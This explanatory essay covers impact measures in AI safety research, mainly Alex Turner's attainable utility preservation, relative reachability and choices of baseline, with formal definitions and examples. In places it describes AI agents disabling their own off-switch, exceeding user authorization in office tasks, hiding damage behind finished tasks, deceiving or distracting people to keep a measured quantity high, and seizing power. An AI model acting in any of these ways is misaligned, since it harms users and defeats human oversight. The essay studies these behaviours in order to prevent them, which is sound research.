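# Impact as a change in an agent's power to achieve its goals

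## What is an impact measure, and what did the early ones measure?

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an action affects the world. AI safety researchers want such rules as a safeguard. Designers give a system a task and subtract each action's score from the system's reward, so it has a reason to do the task without disrupting its surroundings. The measure supplements the task, and Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Worrying about the Vase* (June 2018), called it an additional precaution.

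Most of the difficulty is in deciding what the rule should count. Early proposals counted differences in the world, such as particles out of place or objects turned into other objects. Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University, made one of these proposals. Three months later he argued that all of them rested on the wrong idea, and that an event is impactful when it changes what some agent can achieve. This eventually led him to an unusual approach to safe AI, which lets a system pursue its goal but penalizes it for becoming more able to achieve that goal.

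### Why anyone wants low impact

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The designers reward it only for moving the box. The robot will probably knock the vase over if that is even slightly faster, because its reward function (the rule that assigns its score) has no penalty for breaking the vase.

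Subtracting reward for a broken vase discourages the robot from breaking vases, but not from shorting an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and nobody can list every such thing beforehand. Changes that the agent causes but its task did not require are called side effects. Amodei and colleagues expect them to be bad on average, since the room is probably the way it is partly because people like it that way.

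Designers can fix the reward function after they see the vase break. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats this as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it before the next round. But a correction only affects what happens next. If a factory robot has wrecked an expensive machine, a better reward function the next morning won't bring the machine back, and the designers can no longer get what they really wanted from it. So the agent can make mistakes in the early rounds, as long as the designers can still achieve what they want in later ones.

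In the opening post of *Reframing Impact*, Turner argues that a safeguard shouldn't rely on the system learning what people value, vases included, because it has to work when the main plan fails. A safeguard that depends on correctly learned values fails exactly when the system learns those values incorrectly.

The problem in the thought experiment now appears in tests of real systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. The agent went beyond what the user had authorized in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, for instance by writing to the wrong object, and the rate rose to 38.8% on ambiguous requests. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which concerns coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for a run that finishes the task but also causes damage, and points out that the finished task may reassure the user.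 This is a problem for the repeated game, because designers correct only what they notice.

### The notation

The formal work uses a model called a Markov decision process. A *state* $s$ is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. An *action* $a$ is something the agent can do in one time step, after which the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives a number for each action in each state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward $k$ steps away the weight $\gamma^k$.

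Two quantities follow from these. The optimal value of a state is the most discounted reward that any policy can expect to collect from there:

$$V^*(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t = s\right]$$

The action value is the same thing with the first move fixed. The agent takes $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards, from whatever state $s'$ it lands in:

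$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot receives a reward of 1 on the step that delivers the box. The straight route, with the vase in the first square, takes three steps, and the detour takes five. Stepping into the vase then has an action value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and stepping aside has an action value of $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, so the robot gains only 0.154 in value by stepping into the vase.

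$V^*$ is also the formal version of what Turner calls *attainable utility*: how well an agent can achieve a given goal from its current state. These definitions assume that the agent follows the best policy for $R$. Turner has since added a warning to his site's copy of the 2018 post that it is a misconception to read reward functions as specifying a trained system's goals, because reward in training often works more like a learning rate for each data point. The mathematics still holds, but how it applies to any particular trained system is a separate question.

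One more piece is the *no-op*, written $\varnothing$, the action of doing nothing. For the robot its value is $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, since the robot loses one step and then carries on. Its real use is as a standard of comparison. To say how much an action changed, one has to say compared with what, and the usual answer is "compared with doing nothing". Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of a penalty along this line. One choice is the baseline state $s'_t$, and the other is the deviation $d$ of the actual state from it. With a penalty weight $\lambda$, which sets how heavily impact counts, the agent receives

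$$R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

If the detour incurs no impact penalty, the robot goes around the vase as soon as $\lambda d$ for the breakage exceeds 0.154. A flat ban on irreversible changes would also save the vase, but it would prevent the robot from making an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible. With a penalty, the robot can still make the omelette if the reward is large enough to outweigh it.

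A poorly chosen baseline can give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a sushi restaurant that takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. If the baseline is instead the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent can have a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt lifts the vase off, collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline world. Turner's variant, *stepwise inaction*, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the reason to undo the rescue.

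The stepwise baseline has its own flaw. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan described a robot that opens a door on its way out, knowing that the wind will blow in and smash a vase. Once the door is open, "doing nothing" already includes the smashed vase, so the robot has no reason to shut the door behind it. Turner replied that he did not yet know a clean way to keep the benefits of the stepwise baseline while avoiding this problem. Amodei and colleagues also point out that doing nothing is not always passive, for example when a robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

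### What the early measures counted

The simplest measure of deviation is the distance between world states. In 2018 Turner gave the example of total particle displacement, which adds up how far everything has moved. For the broken vase, this is the combined distance traveled by the shards and the water. But the total is larger when the robot carries a vase unharmed to the next room than when it smashes one on the spot. And because distance is symmetric, preventing a breakage that would otherwise have happened counts as much as causing one.

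*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed a coarser distance. It describes the world by millions or billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It then compares the probabilities of their values given that the AI was switched on with the probabilities given that it was not. The penalty is the largest difference. The aim was to detect an AI taking over the world, which could hardly do so without disturbing some of the variables. Breaking one vase would barely affect the penalty unless somebody had included a variable for it.

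Turner's whitelisting proposal of June 2018 counted changes in what objects are. The agent assigns probabilities to what each object might be. If it was 80% sure that an object was a "vase" and after a collision is 80% sure that it is "shards", then 0.8 of the probability has moved from one class to another, and the agent is penalized in proportion. Changes on a list of permitted ones, which the designers build from examples, are not penalized. Whitelisting improves on distance measures in that each entry permits a change in only one direction, so an agent allowed to mend a vase is not thereby allowed to break one.

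Turner tested whitelisting in 100 random grid worlds of at most five squares by five. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the whitelisting agent, at reasonable levels of sensor noise, finished every level without breaking anything. The test was easy because the worlds consisted of clearly labeled objects. According to Turner, the method would not penalize an agent for passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, because the object would still be a hard drive. The agent was also "clingy", his word for one that prevents other people from changing things as well as avoiding changes itself, so it might stop the owner of a vase from throwing it away.

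Krakovna and colleagues counted lost access to states. An existing approach asked only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state, and gave the maximum penalty of 1 if it could not. A broken vase scores 1, but so do a hundred broken vases, and an agent that has broken one may as well go on. Their replacement, *relative reachability*, averages the loss over every state $y$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all states:

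$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\text{Reach}(s'_t; y) - \text{Reach}(s_t; y),\, 0\big)$$

Here $\text{Reach}(x;y)$ is, leaving discounting aside, the best achievable probability of ever getting from $x$ to $y$.

Suppose a room has several vases, each either whole or broken, and a robot that can walk anywhere. While all the vases are whole, every combination of whole and broken is still reachable. Once one breaks, the half of all states in which that vase is whole becomes permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. Two broken vases give a penalty of 3/4, and $k$ of them give $1 - 2^{-k}$. The measure therefore penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but each further breakage adds less, and the eleventh adds only about 0.0005. Because every state has the same weight, breaking a Ming vase also counts the same as breaking a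 jam jar.

### From the vase to attainable utility

Two earlier ideas were close to Turner's. Armstrong and Levinstein also considered taking a large set of utility functions and checking that switching the AI on makes little expected difference to any of them. This compares how well the world would turn out by many standards, rather than what anyone could bring about. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing *empowerment*, an information-theoretic measure of an agent's control over its future. They saw that this would not quite work, because a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of control, and a robot might smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

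Turner changed his mind in the post *Towards a New Impact Measure* (18 September 2018), where he wrote that "the problem comes from thinking about 'effects on the world'" and proposed measuring changes in attainable utility instead. His method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes the agent for increasing or decreasing how well it could achieve a range of goals. He tested AUP on seven small grid worlds. He estimated that its nearest rival, relative reachability, would have passed six of them, so AUP's predicted advantage on these tests was a single grid world, the one in which the agent can disable its own off-switch.

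The 2019 paper on conservative agency expressed AUP in the notation above and compared it with relative reachability. The agent had a primary goal, which was the reward function for its task, and a set of auxiliary goals, which were other reward functions used only to measure what it could achieve. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random. In a world where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, as few as five auxiliary goals were enough to keep it from doing so. They also showed that relative reachability is a special case of their method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during operation.

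Turner was unhappy with how he had explained all this in 2018, so from July 2019 into 2020 he rewrote it as a sequence of posts, *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019). Its three parts cover what impact is, how agents affect one another's abilities, and how to penalize impact. In the post of 1 October 2019, he disowned whitelisting and said he had deliberately kept vases out of the early posts because he saw their popularity as a symptom of framing the problem wrongly. Around the same time, he reviewed his 2018 post and restated its argument without any auxiliary goals. He now thought that an agent would mostly have reason to hurt people in order to become more able to achieve its own goals. He therefore asked what would happen if an agent maximized a utility function while penalizing itself for becoming more able to maximize that function.

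## Why say that impact happens to agents and not to the world?

Turner came to think that "Which events are impactful?" was the wrong question to start from. Someone who asks it will look at the events and soon ask how different the world is after them. In *Reframing Impact* he instead asked why people *think* some things are big deals. He took this approach from an essay about free will. Even if "Do I have free will?" has no answer, "Why do I think I have free will?" must have one, because people do think so and something causes them to.

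In the early posts, Turner therefore described a series of odd events and asked how big a deal each would be to different observers. These posts were about the human sense of impact. He left the question of what an AI system should be penalized for until later.

### Pebbles, Iniron, an asteroid and a traffic jam

XYZ is a Pebblehoarder, one of a race of robots on the planet Pebblia who value only collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which Pebblehoarders consider worthless. If XYZ doesn't know that it can make more pebbles, this is about as bad for XYZ as the destruction of the Earth would be for a human. A human who hears the news might wonder how it will affect relations with Pebblia, but the obsidian itself doesn't matter to her. Even among Pebblehoarders, the reaction depends on what they value. If a distant colony loses its pebbles, that matters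 to those who care about the total number of collections, but not to those who care only about their own.

People on Earth learn that somebody is torturing humans on Iniron, a distant planet, and feel an urge to help. XYZ feels none, because no pebbles are at stake. It would feel none even on Iniron, where it would consider only how the situation affected its own concerns.

Turner then imagines an asteroid striking the Earth and considers four observers: a human on Earth, a human on Pebblia, the robot XYZ on Earth and XYZ on Pebblia. The strike matters to a human anywhere in the cosmos. It matters to XYZ only if XYZ is on Earth, because it would be destroyed and couldn't hoard pebbles. Turner calls an effect that matters only to agents with particular goals "value impact", and one that matters to nearly any agent in that position "objective impact".

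In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) points out that a traffic jam is a big deal to commuters who are late and to hardly anyone else. Similarly, if the Sun exploded, everyone on Earth would care, but an alien far away would just see a bright star and have no reason to care. The Sun example also shows that impact depends on expectations. People who had grown up expecting the explosion would be overjoyed to learn that it was not coming. The rest of us already expect the Sun to survive, so its survival has no impact on us.

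Turner then gave his readers fifteen minutes to find one sentence, in everyday language, that explains all these reactions. His answer is that an event is a big deal to you when it changes your ability to get what you want.

Readers proposed several other definitions of impact. One suggested that a big deal is whatever feels surprising, measured as a percentage change from what you expected. Another reader replied that percentages rank losses in the wrong order. If your utility falls from 100 to 1 and later from 1 to 0, the later fall is 100% and the earlier one only 99%, yet you would try much harder to prevent the earlier one. A third reader proposed measuring impact by how much you have to change what you do to reach your goals. A fourth proposed the change in expected utility, which is close to Turner's answer, although he distinguishes what an agent expects to get from what it could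 get.

Turner's sentence fits most of the stories easily. XYZ can no longer hoard pebbles, and the late commuter can no longer arrive on time. Iniron is harder because, as one reader noticed, the torture was already going on before anybody on Earth heard about it, so the news did not change the situation there. Turner covers this case by saying that people feel impacted when they change their *beliefs* about how well they can get what they want. A woman who wants nobody to suffer has learned that the world is further from what she wants than she had thought. This makes impact depend on beliefs as well as values, which creates a problem for anyone who wants a machine to preserve people's ability to get what they want.

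### Three arguments against world state

Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), rejects the rival view that impact is mainly about how much the state of the world changes. He grants that something has to be physically different for an event to feel impactful, but he denies that the size of the physical difference explains the size of the impact.

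If something jumbled up a great many stars that nobody could ever reach, the state of the world would change enormously, but the change wouldn't matter to us.

An event can also have an impact without changing what objects are. Turner had earlier defined impact as such a change, and when he gave himself three minutes to think of counterexamples, he listed losing your keys, being stuck in a locked room, failing a crucial exam, going blind and having your heart broken. None of these transforms an object the way smashing a vase does. He also listed swallowing a pill that makes you think murder is fine. The pill fits his later definition only if you judge it by the goals you had before you swallowed it, because afterwards you might be quite able to get what you then want.

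The stars example shows that a huge physical change can have no impact if nobody lives near the stars or minds how they are arranged. An astronomer who loved the old constellations would lose something she wanted, so under Turner's definition the change would have an impact on her.

Ricardo Meneghin, commenting on TurnTrout's post, disputed the premise that moving the stars is a huge change. Meneghin argued that it is huge only to someone who compares complete physical descriptions of the universe, which no agent does. An agent works with an internal picture of the world that leaves out details irrelevant to it, such as the air it displaces when it moves. If an AI system considers humans so important that it may have to kill them to reach its goal, then humans have a large weight in its picture. Meneghin concluded that distance within that picture is a useful impact measure, and that designers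 get it without extra work.

The first half of this seems right, and it mostly supports Turner's view. Which details are irrelevant depends on what the agent is trying to do, so a distance measured in a picture that leaves them out depends on the agent's goals too. The second half is more doubtful, because the weights reflect what matters to the machine. XYZ's picture of Iniron would show the pebbles in detail and the humans only vaguely. An AI system might likewise give weight to people who can obstruct it and almost none to people who just live downstream of its factory.

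Kaj Sotala, another commenter, offered an account of where such pictures come from. Suppose you want a large pile of money that is fifty steps in front of you, behind you, or to your left or right. These are different states of the world, but you can get the money in any of them, so it is useful to group them as "money within reach". If the money is on the Moon, you can't get it, and you still can't if somebody moves it to Alpha Centauri. Both places count as "out of reach", so the move doesn't feel like an impact. On Sotala's account, people divide up the world according to what they can do with it, which would explain why ordinary descriptions of the world often track impact fairly well.

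An *ontology* is an account of what the world consists of, such as particles, objects, or water and fire. Turner poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks people compute impact directly from the details of the world. Either the computation depends on the person's ontology or it doesn't.

Suppose you had no idea what matter consists of, but could still go about your day, and you received a $20,000 bonus. Turner predicts that imagining this feels as impactful as imagining the bonus with your usual beliefs about matter. If you computed impact using your theory of matter, confusion about matter should have confused your sense of impact.

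This seems right about quarks and water molecules. But the thought experiment lets you keep your ideas of money, employers and shops, and someone who lost those would not understand a bonus. Turner concedes in a note that an ontology will do as long as it can represent what you care about. So the bonus example counts against theories that tie impact to fine physical detail, such as total particle displacement, but only weakly against a theory that describes the world in terms of houses, savings and friends.

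Turner uses the example of an *ontological crisis*, in which someone's picture of what exists collapses, to argue that the computation depends on the person's ontology. If it didn't, the sense of impact should survive any change of ontology. In his example, a person reads a physics textbook, concludes that there are only particles, and infers that love can't be real. Most people eventually realize that valuable things can consist of parts, and they recover. Until then, according to Turner, they don't know what is a big deal. He had gone through such a crisis two years earlier and vividly remembered this uncertainty, which ended when the crisis did.

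As Turner's definition predicts, the crisis disturbs the sense of impact and the bonus case does not. In the bonus case you are ignorant about matter, but you still know what you want. In the crisis you no longer know whether there is anything to want, so you can't tell whether your ability to get it has changed.

This anecdote is weak evidence because it is one man's memory of a bad period, and a person in distress might be unsure what matters for many other reasons. It also doesn't favor Turner's view over a theory that weights the parts of the world by how much people value them, since someone who has lost track of her values can't supply the weights. It does count against a theory that gives values no role.

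Sotala doubted that most crises reach a person's deepest values, which he took to be feelings such as being loved or safe. He thought people use those values to repair the ontology, and gave a legal example. American law used to hold that a landowner owned everything above the land to an indefinite height. This worked until airplanes arrived, when it would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, appealing to common sense. The old concept of land was two-dimensional, and lawmakers revised it to suit what people wanted to do. Turner liked this account but was puzzled about how people could judge whether a new ontology serves their values if the crisis has left those values undefined.

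A commenter called jollybard objected that a new ontology doesn't make "cat" or "vase" meaningless, because people translate the old concepts into the new terms. Turner answered that this was a large part of his point. Together, the bonus and the crisis establish roughly the same thing, that people's sense of impact survives a change of ontology as long as they can still find the things they care about in the new one.

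### Reachable states, weighted by how much we care

A defender of world states could propose, as a compromise, that impact is a change in which states of the world we can reach, weighted by how much we care about each state. This gives the inaccessible stars no weight, and it improves on relative reachability, which weights all states equally. Turner responds that this is a more complicated version of his own theory.

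Whether he is right depends on how one combines the weights. Suppose a stall sells chocolate ice cream, which is worth 10 to you, and vanilla, which is worth 9, and you can afford one. One way to apply the compromise is to add up the weights of everything you can reach:

$$10 + 9 = 19.$$

Attainable utility depends on the best you can do:

$$\max(10, 9) = 10.$$

| What sells out | Loss in the weighted sum | Loss in attainable utility |
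|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 9 | 0 |
| Chocolate | 10 | 1 |

The two theories give very different results. If the vanilla sells out while you are waiting to order chocolate, you hardly notice, but the weighted sum falls by almost half. If the chocolate sells out, you are slightly disappointed and buy vanilla. A weighted sum of reachable states is therefore a real rival to Turner's theory, but it does worse on this example because it matches neither reaction, while the maximum matches both.

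The other way to apply the compromise is to weigh the states along each course of action and count only the best course. This gives the optimal value $V^*$, so here Turner is right that the two theories are the same. The sum does have some merit when people don't know what they will want. A customer who might prefer vanilla tomorrow has a reason to mind if the stall stops selling it for good. We can account for this in Turner's theory by considering what she could attain under each preference she might have.

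In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, no randomness, and no specified reward function, one can calculate the optimal values for every possible reward function from the way actions lead from state to state. Turner proved that one can also recover the structure of the environment from those values. In this setting, a full description of the world therefore contains the same information as a full description of what agents could attain in it.

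This makes his rejection of world states look more like a choice of where to start than a discovery about what exists. You still have to know how the world works to calculate what anyone can attain. But you can't judge how much the differences between two world states matter without an agent that has goals and a position. This is the sense in which impact happens to agents.

### Is the definition true, or true by definition?

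One reader had trouble seeing the claim as anything but a tautology, since something obviously can't be a big deal to you if it doesn't affect whether you get what you want. Turner agreed, but thought it was still worth spelling out because almost all earlier writing on impact had failed to acknowledge that we want an AI system to leave us able to get what we want. People start by asking what big deals have in common and soon end up discussing physical objects such as vases.

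To illustrate this, Turner picked a blog post on relative reachability that called side effects disruptions of the agent's environment. He would say that a broken vase is a side effect because we can't easily repair it. The two descriptions lead to different conclusions if the owner was about to throw the vase away. By breaking the vase, the robot has disrupted its environment just as much, but it has hardly reduced anyone's ability to achieve their goals.

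Still, Turner can't treat the whole theory as a tautology, because at the end of the sequence he was only 95% confident that it describes how people feel impacted. It is close to trivial that a big deal for someone has to bear on something she wants. But the theory also claims that impact depends on her *ability* to get it, rather than on surprise or how much her plans have to change. That claim could be false, and readers aimed two of their counterexamples at it.

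One of them concerned a taxi driver. When a passenger names a destination, the driver's plans for the next half hour change completely, but one address is no better or worse for him than another. The reader thought this was impact without gain or loss, and that there could also be loss without impact, as when your prospects get worse but your strategy stays the same. Turner replied that one can study how much plans change, but that he meant something else by impact, and that to him hearing the address feels like learning a fact.

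This is partly a dispute about a word, and Turner is entitled to choose his meaning, but his choice has a drawback. The reader remarked that "how *well*" you can get what you want assumes a single scale from worse to better, whereas some changes make a life different without making it better or worse. Suppose an AI system moved everyone in a town to another town and gave them equally good houses and jobs. If they were equally able to get what they wanted there, there would be no impact under his definition. Many of them would surely call the move a big deal, and Turner would have to answer that staying put was one of the things they wanted.

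The other counterexample is an alien planet whose joy and suffering exactly cancel out by your own moral standards. You learn that something vaporized it long ago. You could never have affected it, and the news changes neither your expected utility nor what you should do next. The reader said it still feels momentous. He suggested that the feeling is a proxy that normally tracks effects on our values and our ability to achieve them but misfires in contrived cases.

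Turner said that under those assumptions it didn't feel impactful to him at all. He added that readers who look for edge cases will probably find some, because he can only convey the feeling he means through examples and can't easily clarify it without access to their emotions. That is candid, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because he can always classify a feeling that doesn't fit as a different one. The reader's own suggestion seems better. A proxy that misfires over a planet designed to fool it is still a proxy for something, and the case doesn't refute Turner's account of what that is. It is also doubtful that anyone can imagine a whole planet dying and feel the joy and suffering balance to zero.

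Readers also disagreed about less exotic cases. One did not find the exploding Sun impactful, because life would go on as usual until the moment it stopped. He compared learning that the Sun will survive to being in a doomsday cult on the morning after the predicted date, when members are more likely to ask what they should do now than to celebrate. Turner was puzzled that anyone could feel so little on learning that their family would live. He had tried out the first part of the sequence on about 20 people, for whom the intuitions worked, and had asked his friends strange questions. He acknowledged that some of his conclusions might hold only for people like him. The responses of about 20 readers, who presumably had interests like his, don't much support a 95% credence about people in general.

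### From a feeling to a safeguard

In a comment on Turner's post, Daniel Filan asked why one would analyze the English word "impact" at all. He would have started from situations in which an AI system might do something undesirably drastic, and looked for what they have in common. Turner replied that he had chosen his order of presentation mostly to make the ideas easier to explain. He said the intuitions about impact happened to be clear and to lead to what we want from a low-impact system, which is that it carries out decent plans but has no incentive to catastrophically reduce what we can attain. If the intuitions had been misleading, he would have worked from test cases. He also worried that people who discuss test cases before agreeing on the goal tend to mix up different concerns.

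The answer to Filan's question makes the survey of feelings less important than it seems. A person can want an AI system to leave her able to live as she likes even if Turner is wrong about what she feels when a planet explodes.

The feelings would be a dangerous target anyway. John Wentworth pointed out that people's utility functions apply to the things in their own model of the world, some of which don't exist. For example, some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. Write $X$ for the things in such a person's model and $u$ for her utility function. If an AI system tries to preserve her ability to achieve a high *expected* utility $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, it can do well by keeping her able to convince herself that the ghosts are happy, so this goal rewards deception. Preserving her ability to achieve a high $u(X)$ itself has no clear meaning, because there are no ghosts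 to make happy.

Turner agreed and added a worse case, in which a man is driving toward a cliff and is about to realize it. The realization would sharply lower his estimate of what he can attain, so a clever system with the goal of preventing that drop would distract him. Turner concluded that the formal definitions were not good enough to serve as an AI system's explicit objective.

A commenter called riceissa raised a more basic difficulty. A system must understand in detail what people want, and the concepts they think in, to know how much an action affects their ability to get what they want. Without that understanding, it will either do nothing or make a lot of mistakes. Measures based on world state seem to need much less knowledge of people. The commenter also asked what the theory of attainable utility would add if researchers did manage to teach machines human values.

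Matthew Barnett replied that the understanding might not need to be very good. A system that maximizes a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe, but one that only uses slightly wrong functions to measure its impact might be fine. He cited Turner and colleagues' finding that their agents tended to preserve the ability to optimize the correct reward function even when it was not among the auxiliary goals.

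Turner, by contrast, said that his theory so far only described why people find things impactful, and that he had not yet proposed anything to build. He added that if it is so hard for a machine to work out its impact on humans, perhaps it shouldn't try. He suggested that riceissa consider instead why an AI system pursuing a goal would have any reason to affect us catastrophically, and whether it would have the same reason to affect the Pebblehoarders.

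## What counts as ability, and when does its loss matter to every agent?

An event that is bad for both humans and Pebblehoarders has to take away something both need, even though their goals have nothing in common. According to Turner, both lose ability. But "ability to get what you want" has at least two meanings. It can mean what you would get if you acted as well as possible, or what you will probably get given how you actually make decisions.

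### The best plan and the likely result

In a comment on *Attainable Utility Theory*, the post that explains Turner's definition of impact, a reader asked how attainable utility relates to expected utility. The reader thought the two should be nearly the same for anyone who expects to maximize. Turner called this a great catch and promised to answer it in the post after next.

Expected utility is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities, which depend partly on what the agent will do. Turner describes the optimal value $V^*$ as a very particular kind of expected utility because it assumes that the agent follows the best policy.

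His example is a sad person with three options. There is a 90% chance that she mopes and watches Netflix, which is worth 1 to her. There is a 6% chance that she texts her ex, which is worth −500, and a 4% chance that she gets some work done, which is worth 10. Her expected utility is

$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.06 \times (-500) + 0.04 \times 10 = -28.7.$$

Her best plan is to work, so by the other measure she can attain 10.

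A reader asked Turner whether it would be a big deal if one of these options disappeared. The answer depends on the measure. Suppose that when an option disappears, she divides its probability between the other two in proportion to their existing probabilities.

| What becomes impossible | Change in the best plan | Change in the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Texting her ex | 0 | +30.1 |
| Working | −9 | −1.6 |
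| Watching Netflix | 0 | −267.3 |

If her phone dies, her best plan is as good as before, but her prospects improve greatly. If the Netflix connection fails, her best plan is still unaffected, but she becomes 60% likely to text her ex. A friend who knew her well would worry about the Netflix connection, not her access to work.

For people, Turner sides with the friend. He excludes what a person merely "could" do, and says that the attainable utility people calculate seems to be an *on-policy* prediction, meaning a prediction of what will happen given how the agent really behaves. This makes sense because if a shop runs out of the lottery ticket that will win tomorrow, you can no longer get rich by buying it, but you didn't know which ticket would win, so you wouldn't notice the loss.

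In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner describes a thought experiment that fits this reading. Neuroscientists distinguish "liking", the system that makes things enjoyable, from "wanting", the system that motivates people to act. When Turner imagined his wanting system permanently disabled, it felt like imagining a serious loss of executive function. He could still find value in life, but his actions would be unlikely to push the world toward what he preferred. He has lost a great deal of ability if we measure it by predicting what he will do, but none if we count every action his body could still perform.

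This makes Turner's theory of human impact less distinctive than it first seemed. If the prediction that matters already includes your habits and weaknesses, then attainable utility is close to the change in expected utility that one of his readers had proposed. The remaining difference is in how people make the prediction, which Turner does not explain. He assumes that people somehow have reasonable beliefs about what they will do and how events will affect their later decisions, and says nobody knows how to formalize this kind of reasoning.

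The formal models avoid the problem by assuming an agent that always follows the best policy, so its prediction and its best plan are the same. A number calculated this way reflects plans that a real system might never find or carry out.

### Why old news can be a blow

Turner says that the feeling of impact corresponds to *temporal-difference error*, a quantity that many reinforcement learning systems use to learn. Such a system predicts the value of its current state, takes a step, and predicts again from where it has landed. The error is the gap between the two predictions, after allowing for any reward $r_t$ received on the way:

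$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the box-moving robot has $\gamma = 0.9$ and gets a reward of 1 on the third step, when it delivers the box. At the start it predicts $0.81$. After one uneventful step it predicts $0.9$. The robot is closer to its goal, but it expected to be, so the error is $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$. If it instead finds after this step that the only door is locked for good, its new prediction is 0 and the error is $0.9 \times 0 - 0.81 = -0.81$.

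Even if somebody locked that door a week ago, the prediction error occurs when the robot finds out, because that is when its prediction changes. Similarly, the woman who hears about Iniron feels the impact when she hears the news, not when the torture began. The taxi driver who hears an address doesn't change his prediction of how well things will go, so his error is zero.

The earlier prediction matters as much as the later one. Turner asked his readers to imagine living in a maze with the single goal of reaching a gray tile, and then being unable to reach it. He thought this would feel like a huge setback, but only once they understood the maze's rules well enough to realize what had happened. A reader replied that someone with no idea how the maze worked would never have expected to reach the tile and so would have nothing to lose. Turner called this a fair critique and said he had forgotten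 to specify that the tile was reachable at first.

Temporal-difference error also explains why some impacts don't last. Turner describes a plan falling through and the impact vanishing once you notice another plan that isn't much worse. Ignoring discounting, if your plan was worth 10, and for a moment you can only think of one worth 2 before you remember an alternative worth 9, you feel a loss of 8 and then a gain of 7. Your best available plan became worse by only 1, and the rest of the distress came from not having thought of the alternative yet.

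So felt impact doesn't reliably show how much ability someone has lost. A pessimist who expected to lose her house feels less impact when it burns down than an optimist does, though both end up homeless. An agent that predicts everything perfectly never feels impact, and one objection to penalizing gains in ability starts from this fact. AUP doesn't use $\delta$, because it compares the value of acting with the value of doing nothing at the same moment.

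### Objective impact isn't felt everywhere

A promotion usually has both value impact, which depends on your goals, and objective impact, which doesn't. You may have wanted the new position, and the extra money is useful for many purposes.

The asteroid separates the two:

| | On Earth | On Pebblia |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Objective and value impact. She dies, and so do the people she cares about. | Value impact. She can still do most things, but the people she cares about are dead. |
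| XYZ, the Pebblehoarder | Objective impact. It is destroyed and can't hoard pebbles. | No impact. |

Turner warns that "objective" here means that an impact doesn't depend on the agent's goal, not that it affects everyone in the universe. Finding $100 on the street is an objective impact on you because you could use the money whatever your goal was, but it makes no difference to somebody on another continent. Likewise, the asteroid was never going to hit Pebblia, so XYZ on Pebblia isn't an exception to the asteroid's objective impact.

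An agent's "position" has to include more than its location. Turner imagines the ocean submerging a forest. The deer become less able to survive there and the fish become more able to, although both are in the same place and have the same goal. He concludes that impact depends on an agent's capabilities, goals, vantage point and knowledge. To test whether an impact is objective, we therefore have to vary only the goal and keep the rest fixed. By this test, the flood has a large objective impact on anything with a deer's body.

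Readers found the distinction hard to apply. One imagined being equally likely to host a meetup or go on a long bike ride, until a pandemic ruled out one of them, and thought this would have some personal impact but no objective impact. Turner replied that confinement interferes with almost anything a person might want to do, so it has objective impact, and that it also has some value impact if you can't see your family. The same reader asked whether a woman's badly paid job that does a lot of good for her clients has a high objective impact and a low personal one. On that reading, objective impact is something that happens to the world. Turner answered that the two terms only divide up the total impact on one agent, and that they don't trade off against each other. If Mary gets a raise and Bob tells her he likes her, the raise is an objective impact on Mary and Bob's news is a value impact,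 and both are good for her.

An exercise that Turner set shows how a change in ability can help with some goals and hurt others, or affect nearly all of them. You win the lottery, spend most of the money on a majority stake in a logging company, and two months later the company goes under. The prize makes you better at achieving nearly any goal. Buying the stake makes you much better at achieving goals that involve logging and worse at achieving most others, at least until you can find a buyer. The bankruptcy then hurts you whatever your goals are, because you could have sold the stake to pay for something else.

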